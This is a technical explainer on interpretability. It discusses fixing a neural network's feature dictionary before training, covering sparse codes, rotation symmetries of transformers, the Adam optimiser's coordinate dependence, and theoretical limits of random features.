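# Fixing a neural network's feature dictionary before training

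## What a feature dictionary is, and what fixing one in advance means

A feature dictionary is a list of directions in the space of a neural network's internal activations, each meant to represent one property of the input, such as "this text is French". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, usually get this list by recording a finished network's activations and fitting directions to them. In a smaller line of work, the designer chooses the directions before training, from random vectors, hash functions or error-correcting codes, and trains the network to use them without ever updating them. This may restrict the network severely, or not at all if training can assign the features to whatever directions are there. The effect depends largely on what exactly the designer has fixed.

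### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on another list. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss. An activation vector is the list of d numbers that the network holds at one layer for one position in the input. One can picture it as an arrow from the origin in d-dimensional space.

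Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, keep a running activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). It starts as a vector that stands for the token alone, and each layer reads from it and adds something back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers communicate. Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately, through a large number of units called neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one vector to the stream. That vector is the same for every input, but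 it is learned during training.

Much interpretability work assumes that features correspond to directions in these spaces. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that when several features are present at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Whether a text is French may be a complicated function of the text, and only the last step, from feature to vector, has to be linear. This lets a neuron in the next layer pick out such a feature in a single step.

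A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the use of these extra directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. It causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active, but the interference stays low as long as most features are absent most of the time. Superposition became the leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

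Researchers disagree about how much ordinary networks use superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field has misread its classic examples of superposition, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues for studying neurons directly instead of through a learned proxy. The dispute matters less for fixed dictionaries, because a designer who builds in more directions than dimensions deliberately makes room for superposition, whether or not other networks use it.

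### Dictionaries and sparse codes

Write u₁, …, uₘ for m directions in d-dimensional space, each of length 1. These are the atoms, and the matrix D that has them as its columns is the dictionary. It describes an activation vector x as a weighted sum,

x ≈ a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₘuₘ,

in which nearly all the coefficients aᵢ are zero. (Published versions often add a constant vector as well.) The few atoms with nonzero coefficients, together with those coefficients, make up the sparse code of x. Usually m is larger than d, often many times larger.

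How much the atoms interfere with one another depends on their inner products. The inner product of two vectors, ⟨u, v⟩, is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them. The coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is 0 when all atoms are at right angles to one another, which is impossible once m exceeds d, and 1 when two atoms lie on the same line.

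An atom in this sense is just a direction. Some writers use the word more narrowly. For example, the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses it for a direction with a specific function in the model, and questions whether every mechanism in a network breaks down into such atoms.

A case small enough to do by hand has three atoms in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

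Every pair has inner product −0.5, so the coherence is 0.5. Suppose only atom 2 is active, with coefficient 2. The activation vector is then x = (−1, 1.732). To recover the code, a later layer takes the inner product of x with each atom, which gives (−1, 2, −1). It then applies the ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is (0, 2, 0), so the layer has recovered this three-feature code exactly from a two-dimensional vector.

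This works because only one atom was active. The three atoms add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients leaves x unchanged. For example, (0, 2, 0), (1, 3, 1) and (−2, 0, −2) all describe the same vector, and we can single out the first only by requiring few nonzero coefficients. If atoms 1 and 2 are both active with coefficient 1, the same procedure returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right atoms but halves their coefficients. If all three are equally active, x is zero and the coefficients can't be recovered. With five evenly spaced atoms, the procedure makes errors even when only one is active, because neighbours have inner product 0.31 and the ReLU doesn't remove positive values. Elhage and colleagues point out that a negative bias, a small amount subtracted before the ReLU, can remove this false signal.

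### Learning a dictionary after training

In the example the atoms were known. For a trained language model nobody knows them, and one standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give a typical design. Its encoder computes a coefficient for each of m candidate features,

aᵢ = ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ),

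and its decoder adds up learned vectors vᵢ with those coefficients, plus a constant, to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ‖vᵢ‖

averaged over a large collection of recorded activation vectors. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many atoms, with the number λ setting the balance. The length ‖vᵢ‖ is in there to block a cheap trick, which would be to shrink every coefficient and lengthen every vector to match. After training, the vᵢ scaled to length 1 are the dictionary. The language model's own weights stay as they were throughout.

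*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a single matrix to detect features and to write them, so each feature has the same direction for both. Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger algorithms for finding features because a sufficiently strong one might recover features that the network itself cannot read from its activations.

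That worry is part of a more general weakness, which is that nothing in the SAE's loss depends on what the network does with x afterwards. The Apollo Research essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which explain the statistics of the recorded vectors, from features of the model, which its own computations use. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. The inputs are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. An SAE with four atoms will tend to learn one for each combination, because each input then needs only one atom, instead of one for colour and one for shape.

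Let "blue" and "square" be perpendicular directions of length 1. Describing a blue square with both directions incurs a penalty of 2λ, while describing it with one combined atom incurs 1.41λ, since the combined vector has length √2. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower for the combined atom, even though the network uses the separate directions. Reconstruction also does not help separate features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no objective of this kind can reliably do so without further assumptions. Templeton and colleagues write that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

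This makes it appealing to put the dictionary inside the network. A sparse bottleneck is a layer that replaces x with a sum of a few active atoms and passes on only that sum, so everything the later layers learn from this layer comes from those atoms. This settles only part of the doubt, because the later layers receive the summed vector rather than the list of coefficients, and they can read it along other directions. For example, if the dictionary has atoms for "blue square" and "blue circle" but none for "blue", the later layers can still compute with blue.

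### Three things a designer could fix

To fix a dictionary in advance, a designer has to choose three separate things: the directions, when each atom fires, and what each atom means.

Fixing the directions means choosing the matrix D before training and not updating it. Everything before and after the bottleneck still trains. The designer chooses the direction of atom 17, but whether it comes to represent French text, closing brackets or nothing depends on training.

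An atom's firing conditions are which inputs activate it and how strongly. A fixed activation rule does not necessarily fix them. For example, the rule "activate the atom with the largest inner product with x" always picks the same atom for a given activation vector x. But the earlier layers produce x, and as they train, the same sentence can produce a different x and so activate a different atom. The firing conditions are fixed only when each coefficient is a fixed function of the input itself, as happens if nothing trainable comes before the atoms. Fixing them is a much stronger commitment, because the designer then chooses what the layer computes as well as how it represents the result.

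Fixing an atom's meaning is a separate step from fixing when it fires. Bricken and colleagues require an interpretable feature to have a description of when it is active and an account of its effects on later layers that fits that description. An atom with fixed firing conditions may meet neither requirement, because those conditions could be a random function of the input that matches nothing a person could name. To fix a meaning, the designer has to assign one to the atom, such as "French" to atom 17, and then train the network towards it, usually with labelled examples.

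Most fixed-dictionary proposals fix only the directions. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) does this with the ParityTransformer, a language model trained through such a dictionary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing the parts and testing the descriptions. Fixing the directions supplies candidate parts in advance, but researchers still have to describe them and test the descriptions.

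Sparsity doesn't guarantee that an atom represents a single feature either. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that can only be on or off and four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the ambiguous neuron, and the same argument applies to an atom whose direction is fixed.

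### Relabelling, constraint, and a third possibility

Let F(D) be the set of functions that a network with fixed dictionary D can learn, meaning every mapping from inputs to outputs that some setting of its trainable weights produces. A network that also trains its dictionary can produce every function in F(D) for every D, so fixing D can never enlarge the set of functions the network can learn, but it may shrink it.

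A change of dictionary is a relabelling if it alters which direction represents which feature but not which functions the network can learn. A choice of dictionary is a constraint if it stops the network from learning some functions or makes some harder to learn.

The three atoms in the plane can illustrate both. Suppose exactly one atom is active at a time, always with coefficient 1. If all three atoms are rotated by 30 degrees, a trainable matrix in the next layer can rotate them back, so the rotation is only a relabelling and no functions are lost. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about word vectors, which can be multiplied by an invertible matrix M without changing the model if the following weights are multiplied by its inverse. If atoms 2 and 3 point in the same direction, the layer can pass on only two different vectors, so some functions are lost because no later layer can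 respond in three different ways. If the atoms are at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, the three vectors are distinct, so in exact arithmetic every function is still available. But neighbouring atoms are now 0.17 apart instead of 1.73, so a later layer needs weights about ten times as large to tell them apart by the same margin, and training may be slow to find those weights.

To isolate the effect of fixing the directions, an experiment has to compare a fixed dictionary with a learned one in the same sparse bottleneck, not with an ordinary network that has no bottleneck. A sparse bottleneck restricts the network even when its dictionary is learned. For example, if the dictionary has three atoms in the plane and only one can be active at a time, with any positive coefficient, the layer can output only points on three rays, whether their directions are fixed or learned.

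Training may also find different functions even though the set of functions the network can compute stays the same, a possibility the two definitions don't quite cover. Many settings of the weights can fit the same data, and which one training reaches depends on the path it takes. Networks without any nonlinear function are the standard example. Several such layers compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, but Elhage and colleagues note that the way they learn can be quite complex.

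A network with a fixed dictionary might differ from one with a learned dictionary because of how the atoms overlap. Suppose a later layer reads the stream through a weight vector w, and one training step on an input with atom i active adds a small multiple of uᵢ to w. The layer's response to atom j then changes by that multiple times ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩, so learning about one feature slightly affects every feature whose atom overlaps with its own. Training can move the atoms of a learned dictionary until related features overlap and unrelated ones do not. In a fixed dictionary the overlaps are set in advance, and training can only choose which features to assign to which atoms. The resulting network may miss the functions the designer wanted, in which case fixing the dictionary was a constraint, or it may find others that do the job equally well.

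## When trainable weights cancel the choice of directions

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a trainable matrix W, and a designer inserts a fixed matrix P before W, so that the layer computes WPx. If P is invertible, the layer can still compute every function it could before. Setting W = VP⁻¹ reproduces any matrix V the original layer could have learned, because VP⁻¹Px = Vx. The same is true when the trainable matrix is applied before P.

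The choice of P affects how easily training finds that W. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the combined matrix V = WP. Gradient descent with step size η changes W by −ηGPᵀ, and so changes V by −ηGPᵀP. If P is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, PᵀP is the identity and V changes as it would have without P. Multiplying random Gaussian starting weights by P also leaves their distribution unchanged, so training produces the same functions with the same probabilities with or without P. If P instead shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth of its size, PᵀP shrinks that coordinate's part of the update to a hundredth, and the layer learns to use that coordinate 100 times more slowly.

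### Rotating a whole transformer

In a transformer this cancellation can run through the entire network. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate the residual stream by any orthogonal matrix Q and get identical outputs, provided that the weights change to match:

- each token's starting vector e becomes Qe;
- each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WQᵀ, including the final one that produces the predictions;
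- each matrix W that writes to the stream becomes QW, and any constant b added there becomes Qb.

The stream now starts at Qx instead of x. Before each block, RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which depends only on its length. Rotation doesn't change the length, so RMSNorm(Qx) = Q·RMSNorm(x). The reading matrix, now WQᵀ, then produces WQᵀQ·RMSNorm(x) = W·RMSNorm(x), so the nonlinear part of the block receives the same numbers as before. If the block used to write z, it now writes Qz, and the stream becomes Qx + Qz = Q(x + z). The same steps repeat in each block until the final matrix removes the rotation.

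The proof assumes that the network does not scale each coordinate separately after normalising and does not subtract the coordinates' average. Many networks do multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different scales. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, therefore first absorbs the scales into the neighbouring weights. Older transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so the symmetry fails unless the subtraction is also moved into the weights.

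In practice the symmetry holds despite rounding errors. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a trained 200-million-parameter model whose test loss was about 3.02. The rotation raised the loss slightly on average, but by much less than the loss varies between training runs with different random seeds.

For a fixed dictionary, this means that rotating every atom by the same Q only relabels the directions. But the residual stream runs through all the blocks, so they have to share one Q. Suppose a designer puts a sparse bottleneck directly on the stream at each layer and rotates each layer's atoms differently. The matrix after a bottleneck can undo its rotation on the way out, but there is no trainable matrix between the stream and the atoms to undo it on the way in. Adding one there would restore the cancellation. Frozen weights elsewhere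 can also prevent the cancellation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) gives the example of a fixed output layer, which cannot absorb a rotation.

Ordinary training may also settle on an arbitrary rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If two models share their input and output weights, those weights fix some of the directions. The rotation hypothesis comes from small models and concerns only activations; the weights do not line up after the rotation. If it holds more widely, a designer who picks the rotation in advance is choosing something that would otherwise depend on the random seed.

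### More atoms than dimensions

Rotating a dictionary preserves the angles between its atoms. Two dictionaries chosen independently usually have different angles, so a rotation can't map one onto the other, but a non-orthogonal matrix might. If each dictionary has at most d atoms and they are linearly independent, some invertible matrix always works. If there are many more atoms than dimensions, usually no matrix does.

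The choice of directions matters only because a sparse bottleneck selects atoms. Without selection, if the coefficients were a trainable matrix W times the input x, the output would be DWx, where D is the dictionary. As long as the atoms span the space, DW can equal any matrix of the right shape, so every such dictionary would allow the same functions. But if the bottleneck keeps only a few large coefficients, its outputs lie on a collection of lines, planes and higher-dimensional flat pieces, one for each allowed combination of atoms. A later matrix can rotate or stretch the whole collection, but it can't move one piece and leave the others where they are.

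The smallest example has four atoms in the plane, with one active at a time and coefficients of either sign, so that each atom gives a line through the origin. In dictionary A the lines have slopes 0, 1, ∞ (the vertical axis) and 2, and dictionary B differs only in having slope 3 instead of 2. A matrix that keeps the two axes in place can only multiply the horizontal coordinate by a number a and the vertical one by a number b. If it also keeps the line of slope 1 in place, a must equal b. The matrix then keeps every line through the origin in place, so it cannot move the line of slope 2 to slope 3.

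That still leaves the possibility of matching the lines in a different order. The cross-ratio, a number computed from four slopes, rules it out:

(t₁ − t₃)(t₂ − t₄) / [(t₁ − t₄)(t₂ − t₃)].

A matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s) sends a line of slope t to one of slope (r + st)/(p + qt). The difference between two slopes t and t′ then becomes

(ps − qr)(t − t′) / [(p + qt)(p + qt′)].

Each slope occurs once in the top of the cross-ratio and once in the bottom, so all the extra factors cancel and the cross-ratio stays the same. Factors containing an infinite slope cancel too. For dictionary A, taking the slopes in the order 2, 1, 0, ∞ gives a cross-ratio of 2. Over all 24 orders, A gives only 2, ½ and −1, while B gives 3, ⅓, −2, −½, ⅔ and 3/2. The two lists have no number in common, so no linear map carries A onto B in any order.

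The general count works the same way. A line in d dimensions takes d − 1 numbers to specify, since its length doesn't matter, so m lines take m(d − 1). A d-by-d matrix has d² entries, but multiplying the whole matrix by a constant moves no line, which leaves d² − 1 useful ones. For m > d lines in general position, the difference is the number of independent quantities that no linear map can change:

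m(d − 1) − (d² − 1) = (d − 1)(m − d − 1).

A linear map can carry any three distinct lines in the plane onto any other three, so no free parameters remain once such maps are allowed. With four lines, one parameter remains, the cross-ratio. For d = 2,048 and m = 32,768, about 62.9 million parameters remain, out of the 67.1 million needed to specify the dictionary. Reordering the atoms can't reduce this count, because there are only finitely many orders.

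Even this overstates how much the trainable weights can cancel. A matrix that stretches the space changes the atoms' lengths, which can change the selection if the bottleneck selects atoms by comparing their coefficients. If the weights can exactly cancel only rotations and reflections, about 65.0 million numbers remain.

### Why the remaining numbers may matter little

So the weights around a bottleneck can absorb only about 6 percent of the choice of dictionary. The other 94 percent may still have no important effect on what the network learns, because the later layers use the atoms through their inner products, and almost all of these are small in a high-dimensional space.

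A neuron in the next layer that should respond to ten particular atoms out of the 32,768 can use their sum as its weight vector. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have an inner product of typical size 1/√2048, or about 0.022. When one of the ten atoms is active with coefficient 1, the neuron therefore receives 1 plus an error of about 0.07. When a different atom is active instead, the neuron receives only an error, and the largest such error across all the other atoms is usually about 0.3. A threshold of one half separates the two groups. The errors grow when many atoms are active at once.

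This calculation doesn't depend on which random directions the designer drew. A second dictionary could differ from the first in all 62.9 million quantities, and the neuron could still do the same job with the sum of ten different vectors. Designers try to bound the coherence because the size of the overlaps matters, but how the overlaps are arranged hardly does. Mack and colleagues build the ParityTransformer on a related hypothesis, that any nearly orthogonal dictionary with more atoms than dimensions will produce interpretable features when used as a sparse bottleneck. If that hypothesis is right, a designer can choose whichever such dictionary takes the least computation.

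The argument covers only nearly orthogonal dictionaries, though, and training can make related atoms in a learned dictionary overlap. Suppose ten related atoms each have inner product 0.5 with a unit vector c. A neuron could then respond equally to all ten with the weight vector 2c, which has length 2. If the atoms were perpendicular, the same response would require a weight vector of length at least 3.16. The neuron would also respond correctly to an eleventh related atom that it had never trained on, if that atom had the same overlap with c. Random dictionaries could therefore all behave alike and all be worse than a learned one. Whether they are worse depends on how much networks gain from such overlaps, which can't be determined from the algebra.

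### Neurons as a fixed dictionary

Every ordinary MLP layer already has a simple fixed dictionary. If the layer has n neurons, their activations form a vector in n dimensions, and each neuron corresponds to one coordinate axis. The axes are at right angles, so their coherence is 0, and training never moves them. Training only determines when each neuron fires and how the later weights transform its activation.

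Unlike the axes of the residual stream, these axes are not arbitrary, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), the ReLU turns these into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs clockwise by 45 degrees first gives (0, −1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0). Inputs of (0, 0) give the same result after the rotation, so no later layer can tell the two cases apart or undo the rotation.

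Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible matrices can pass through various nonlinear functions. For the ReLU, these are only the ones that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. To test this, they took a small image classifier with about 87 percent accuracy, transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network recovered much less of its accuracy after a random rotation than after a random reordering and rescaling. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes the same limit in language models, where the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of an MLP's hidden layer.

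The nonlinear function also seems to align recognisable concepts with the axes. In one image network, Godfrey and colleagues found fewer interpretable directions as they rotated away from the individual neurons. Rotation did not reduce the number in two networks that had no nonlinear function at that point.

How well training uses these ready-made directions has been in dispute since autumn 2026. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Results from the image model InceptionV1 are more informative about fixed dictionaries. Almost none of the neurons in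 its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. Both versions used coordinate axes as atoms, so the difference in legibility came from how well the rest of the network could learn.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes a language model's neurons fire and what those neurons contribute to its output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two inputs that look unrelated, but it adds the word "John" for both. One refers to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the other to the John of the Gospel of John. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs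 kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons.

A dictionary can have meaningful atoms and still not give a short description of what the network is doing. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts, Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, far more than the few active atoms of a short description.

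The neuron findings are good evidence that training can place recognisable features on directions nobody chose for them. They are weaker evidence for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, because neurons do not overlap within their own layer. They overlap only when they write to the residual stream, which can have fewer dimensions than there are neurons, and the vectors they write along are learned.

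### Adam and the choice of coordinates

The claim that rotations leave training unchanged assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradient. This gives weights with small gradients relatively large steps and makes training depend on the coordinates.

An example with two weights shows that Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so both weights move by the same amount, −η(1, 1). If we describe the same weights in axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41) and Adam's step becomes −η(1, −1). In the original axes, that step is −η(1.41, 0), so the second weight doesn't move. Gradient descent would move the weights by −η(3, 1) in the original axes,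 whichever axes we used to compute the step.

Adam may also be why real residual streams have special coordinates when the symmetry suggests they shouldn't. Elhage and colleagues found that in a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They ruled out normalisation and numerical precision as causes, and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam.

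They then trained a version in which every read from the stream and every write to it passed through its own fixed random rotation. This is very close to choosing directions at random and letting the weights adapt. This version's loss was essentially the same as the ordinary model's, and the extreme values nearly vanished. The special coordinates were apparently a side effect of training and not necessary for reaching that loss.

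In other experiments, rotating the coordinates did hurt training. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that running Adam in randomly rotated coordinates, with all the weights rotated together, slowed training by 16 percent for GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, and by 96 percent for a small image transformer. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports significantly worse results under a random rotation for a GPT-2 model of about the same size.

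These results conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different rotations. Rotating all the weights together mixes weights from different layers, which no choice of dictionary does. Rotating the stream in front of a reading matrix mixes only weights that lead into the same neuron. When Maes and colleagues restricted their rotations in that way, they found no significant slowdown, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Rotating what a matrix writes mixes weights that start from the same neuron, and they found that this did some harm, though less than rotating whole layers. They also found that GPT-2 learned faster in coordinates computed from its gradients than in the standard ones, so the standard axes aren't the best available.

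Training runs can reach a similar loss but learn different functions. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair initially computed exactly the same function, but one had the internal coordinates of its attention layers rotated. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where each model attends differed by 56 percent. Under gradient descent, or a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights, the pairs differed only by rounding error.

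Singh repeated the test on language modelling with small trainable additions to a frozen network. Adam again separated the pairs at the first step, yet their losses on new text ended within 0.0008 of each other. The choice of coordinates affected which solution training found but hardly affected its quality. Quality did suffer when the task was to recover a hidden matrix from too few measurements. Adam's error was 0.570, against 0.201 for the version with one shared scale. A third version, which kept some separate scales but did not depend on the rotation, scored 0.461, so Singh attributes about 30 percent of the gap between the first two to the dependence on coordinates.

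A designer can avoid most of this dependence by changing the optimiser. Singh shows that with Muon, a newer optimiser that works on whole matrices, rotating the weights rotates the updates in the same way. Mack and colleagues train the ParityTransformer's attention and MLP matrices with Muon and its token embeddings with Adam, so rotating the whole dictionary should affect training mainly through the embeddings.

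## Random features: what is lost when the functions themselves are fixed

When only the directions are fixed, training can still decide when each atom fires. Random-feature methods remove that freedom too. They apply fixed functions directly to the input and train only the weights that combine the results. Mathematicians have proved severe limits on what such methods can learn, but whether those limits apply to fixed dictionaries depends on the assumptions in the proofs.

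### Drawing the functions and training only the readout

In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht (2007) set out to speed up kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with stored training examples. The kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2). The prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples, so it becomes slow to compute when there are hundreds of thousands of examples.

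Their method replaces the comparisons with D random functions of the input:

1. Draw D vectors ωⱼ from a standard Gaussian distribution, and D offsets bⱼ uniformly between 0 and 2π.
2. For each input x, compute the features zⱼ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(⟨ωⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ).
3. Find the weights w that minimise the squared error of the prediction w₁z₁(x) + … + w_D z_D(x) on the training data, plus a penalty λ‖w‖².

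Only the third step involves any learning, and it is a linear problem with a single best solution. The method works because the inner product of two feature vectors approximates the kernel. Multiplying out the cosines gives

⟨z(x), z(y)⟩ = (1/D) Σ [cos⟨ωⱼ, x − y⟩ + cos(⟨ωⱼ, x + y⟩ + 2bⱼ)].

The second cosine averages to zero over the random offsets. The first averages to exp(−‖x − y‖²/2) over the Gaussian vectors, which is the kernel. For two inputs at distance 1, the kernel is 0.61, and with 1,000 features the random estimate is typically off by about 0.03. Drawing the ωⱼ from other distributions gives other kernels.

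Random features often did as well as slower methods, but their accuracy depended heavily on the kind of random function used. On a census dataset with 32,000 examples, 500 cosine features gave 14.9 percent test error after 9 seconds of training, compared with 15.1 percent after 7 minutes for an exact kernel machine. On a forest-cover dataset, 5,000 cosine features gave 11.6 percent error, while the exact method reached 2.2 percent in 44 hours. Another kind of random feature lays 50 randomly shifted grids over the input space and records which cell of each grid the input falls in. It also reached 2.2 percent, in 25 minutes. Rahimi and Recht attribute the difference to the task, in which remembering individual regions of the input space helps more than interpolating smoothly between them.

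### Fixed functions against adaptable ones

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, compared n fixed functions with n neurons whose internal weights can adapt to the target. The comparison covers target functions f that take d inputs and don't oscillate too much. Barron measures oscillation by writing f as a sum of waves and adding up their amplitudes, each multiplied by its frequency. The total, C_f, must be at most some number C.

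For every function in the class, some choice of weights gives a network of n adaptable neurons a squared error of at most a constant times C²/n. But for any n fixed functions, the class contains a function that their best linear combination approximates with a squared error of at least a constant times (C/d)² · (1/n)^(2/d).

The exponent 2/d makes the second bound shrink very slowly when there are many inputs. With d = 20, doubling the number of adaptable neurons halves the first bound, while halving the second takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many fixed functions. Reducing the second bound tenfold takes ten billion times as many.

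The proof is an averaging argument. Take 2n functions that are mutually perpendicular and have length 1, where the inner product of two functions is the average of their product over the inputs. The linear combinations of n fixed functions form a space of at most n dimensions. The squared lengths of the 2n functions' projections onto that space add up to at most n, so they average at most one half. At least one function therefore has half or more of its squared length outside the space. In high dimensions, an enormous number of waves at moderate frequencies are mutually perpendicular, so the class contains many functions that any fixed set of n functions approximates poorly.

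The rates are more informative than the absolute numbers, because the constant in Barron's lower bound is so small that at d = 20 the two bounds only cross at around 100 million units. C_f can itself grow exponentially with d, in which case the network needs exponentially many adaptable neurons too. Barron also did not know of an algorithm that provably finds good weights in a reasonable time.

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short, general version of the argument that covers any space of functions chosen before seeing the target, whether random or designed. To approximate N perpendicular functions with an average squared error of ε relative to their size, the space needs at least (1 − ε)N dimensions.

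Parity functions make this concrete. Suppose the input is 20 bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the target is the product of three of them. There are 1,140 ways to choose the three bits, and the resulting functions are all perpendicular. A fixed layer with a linear readout therefore needs at least 1,026 features to keep the average error to 10 percent. Three adaptable ReLU neurons are enough for any one of these targets. If s is the sum of the three chosen bits, their product equals

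−1 + ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 1).

Those three neurons may be hard to find. Hsu notes that efficient algorithms can learn parities, even from noisy labels, if they can choose which inputs to have labeled. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that learns them from random examples with noisy labels. So even when an adaptable network has a great advantage in what it can represent, training may not be able to exploit it.

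### Learning a single neuron

For some targets the advantage is real in training too. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that random features can fail on a target consisting of one ReLU neuron, which gradient-based training learns easily. The result has these conditions:

- The input x has d entries drawn from a standard Gaussian.
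- The target is ReLU(⟨w\*, x⟩ + b\*), where w\* has length d³ and b\* is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size.
- The model is a sum u₁f₁(x) + … + uᵣfᵣ(x), whose features fᵢ come from a distribution that does not depend on the target and are not themselves exponentially large.

If a weighted sum of r random features approximates the target neuron with squared error at most 1/50, then with very high probability r · max|uᵢ| is at least exp(cd)/(200d⁴), where the uᵢ are the readout weights, d is the input dimension and c > 0 is a constant. So either the number of features or the largest readout weight has to grow exponentially with d. For arbitrary features, the theorem guarantees only that some target neuron is this hard to approximate. If the features begin by multiplying the input by a random matrix, as random networks of any depth do, the bound holds for every direction of the target neuron's weight vector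 w\*.

The proof builds a wave out of roughly 6d² ReLU neurons that all share one weight vector. A wave in a random direction is almost uncorrelated with any function chosen beforehand, so the random features can't approximate it without huge weights. Adding up approximations of all the neurons would approximate the wave, so there must be at least one neuron that the random features can't approximate without huge weights either.

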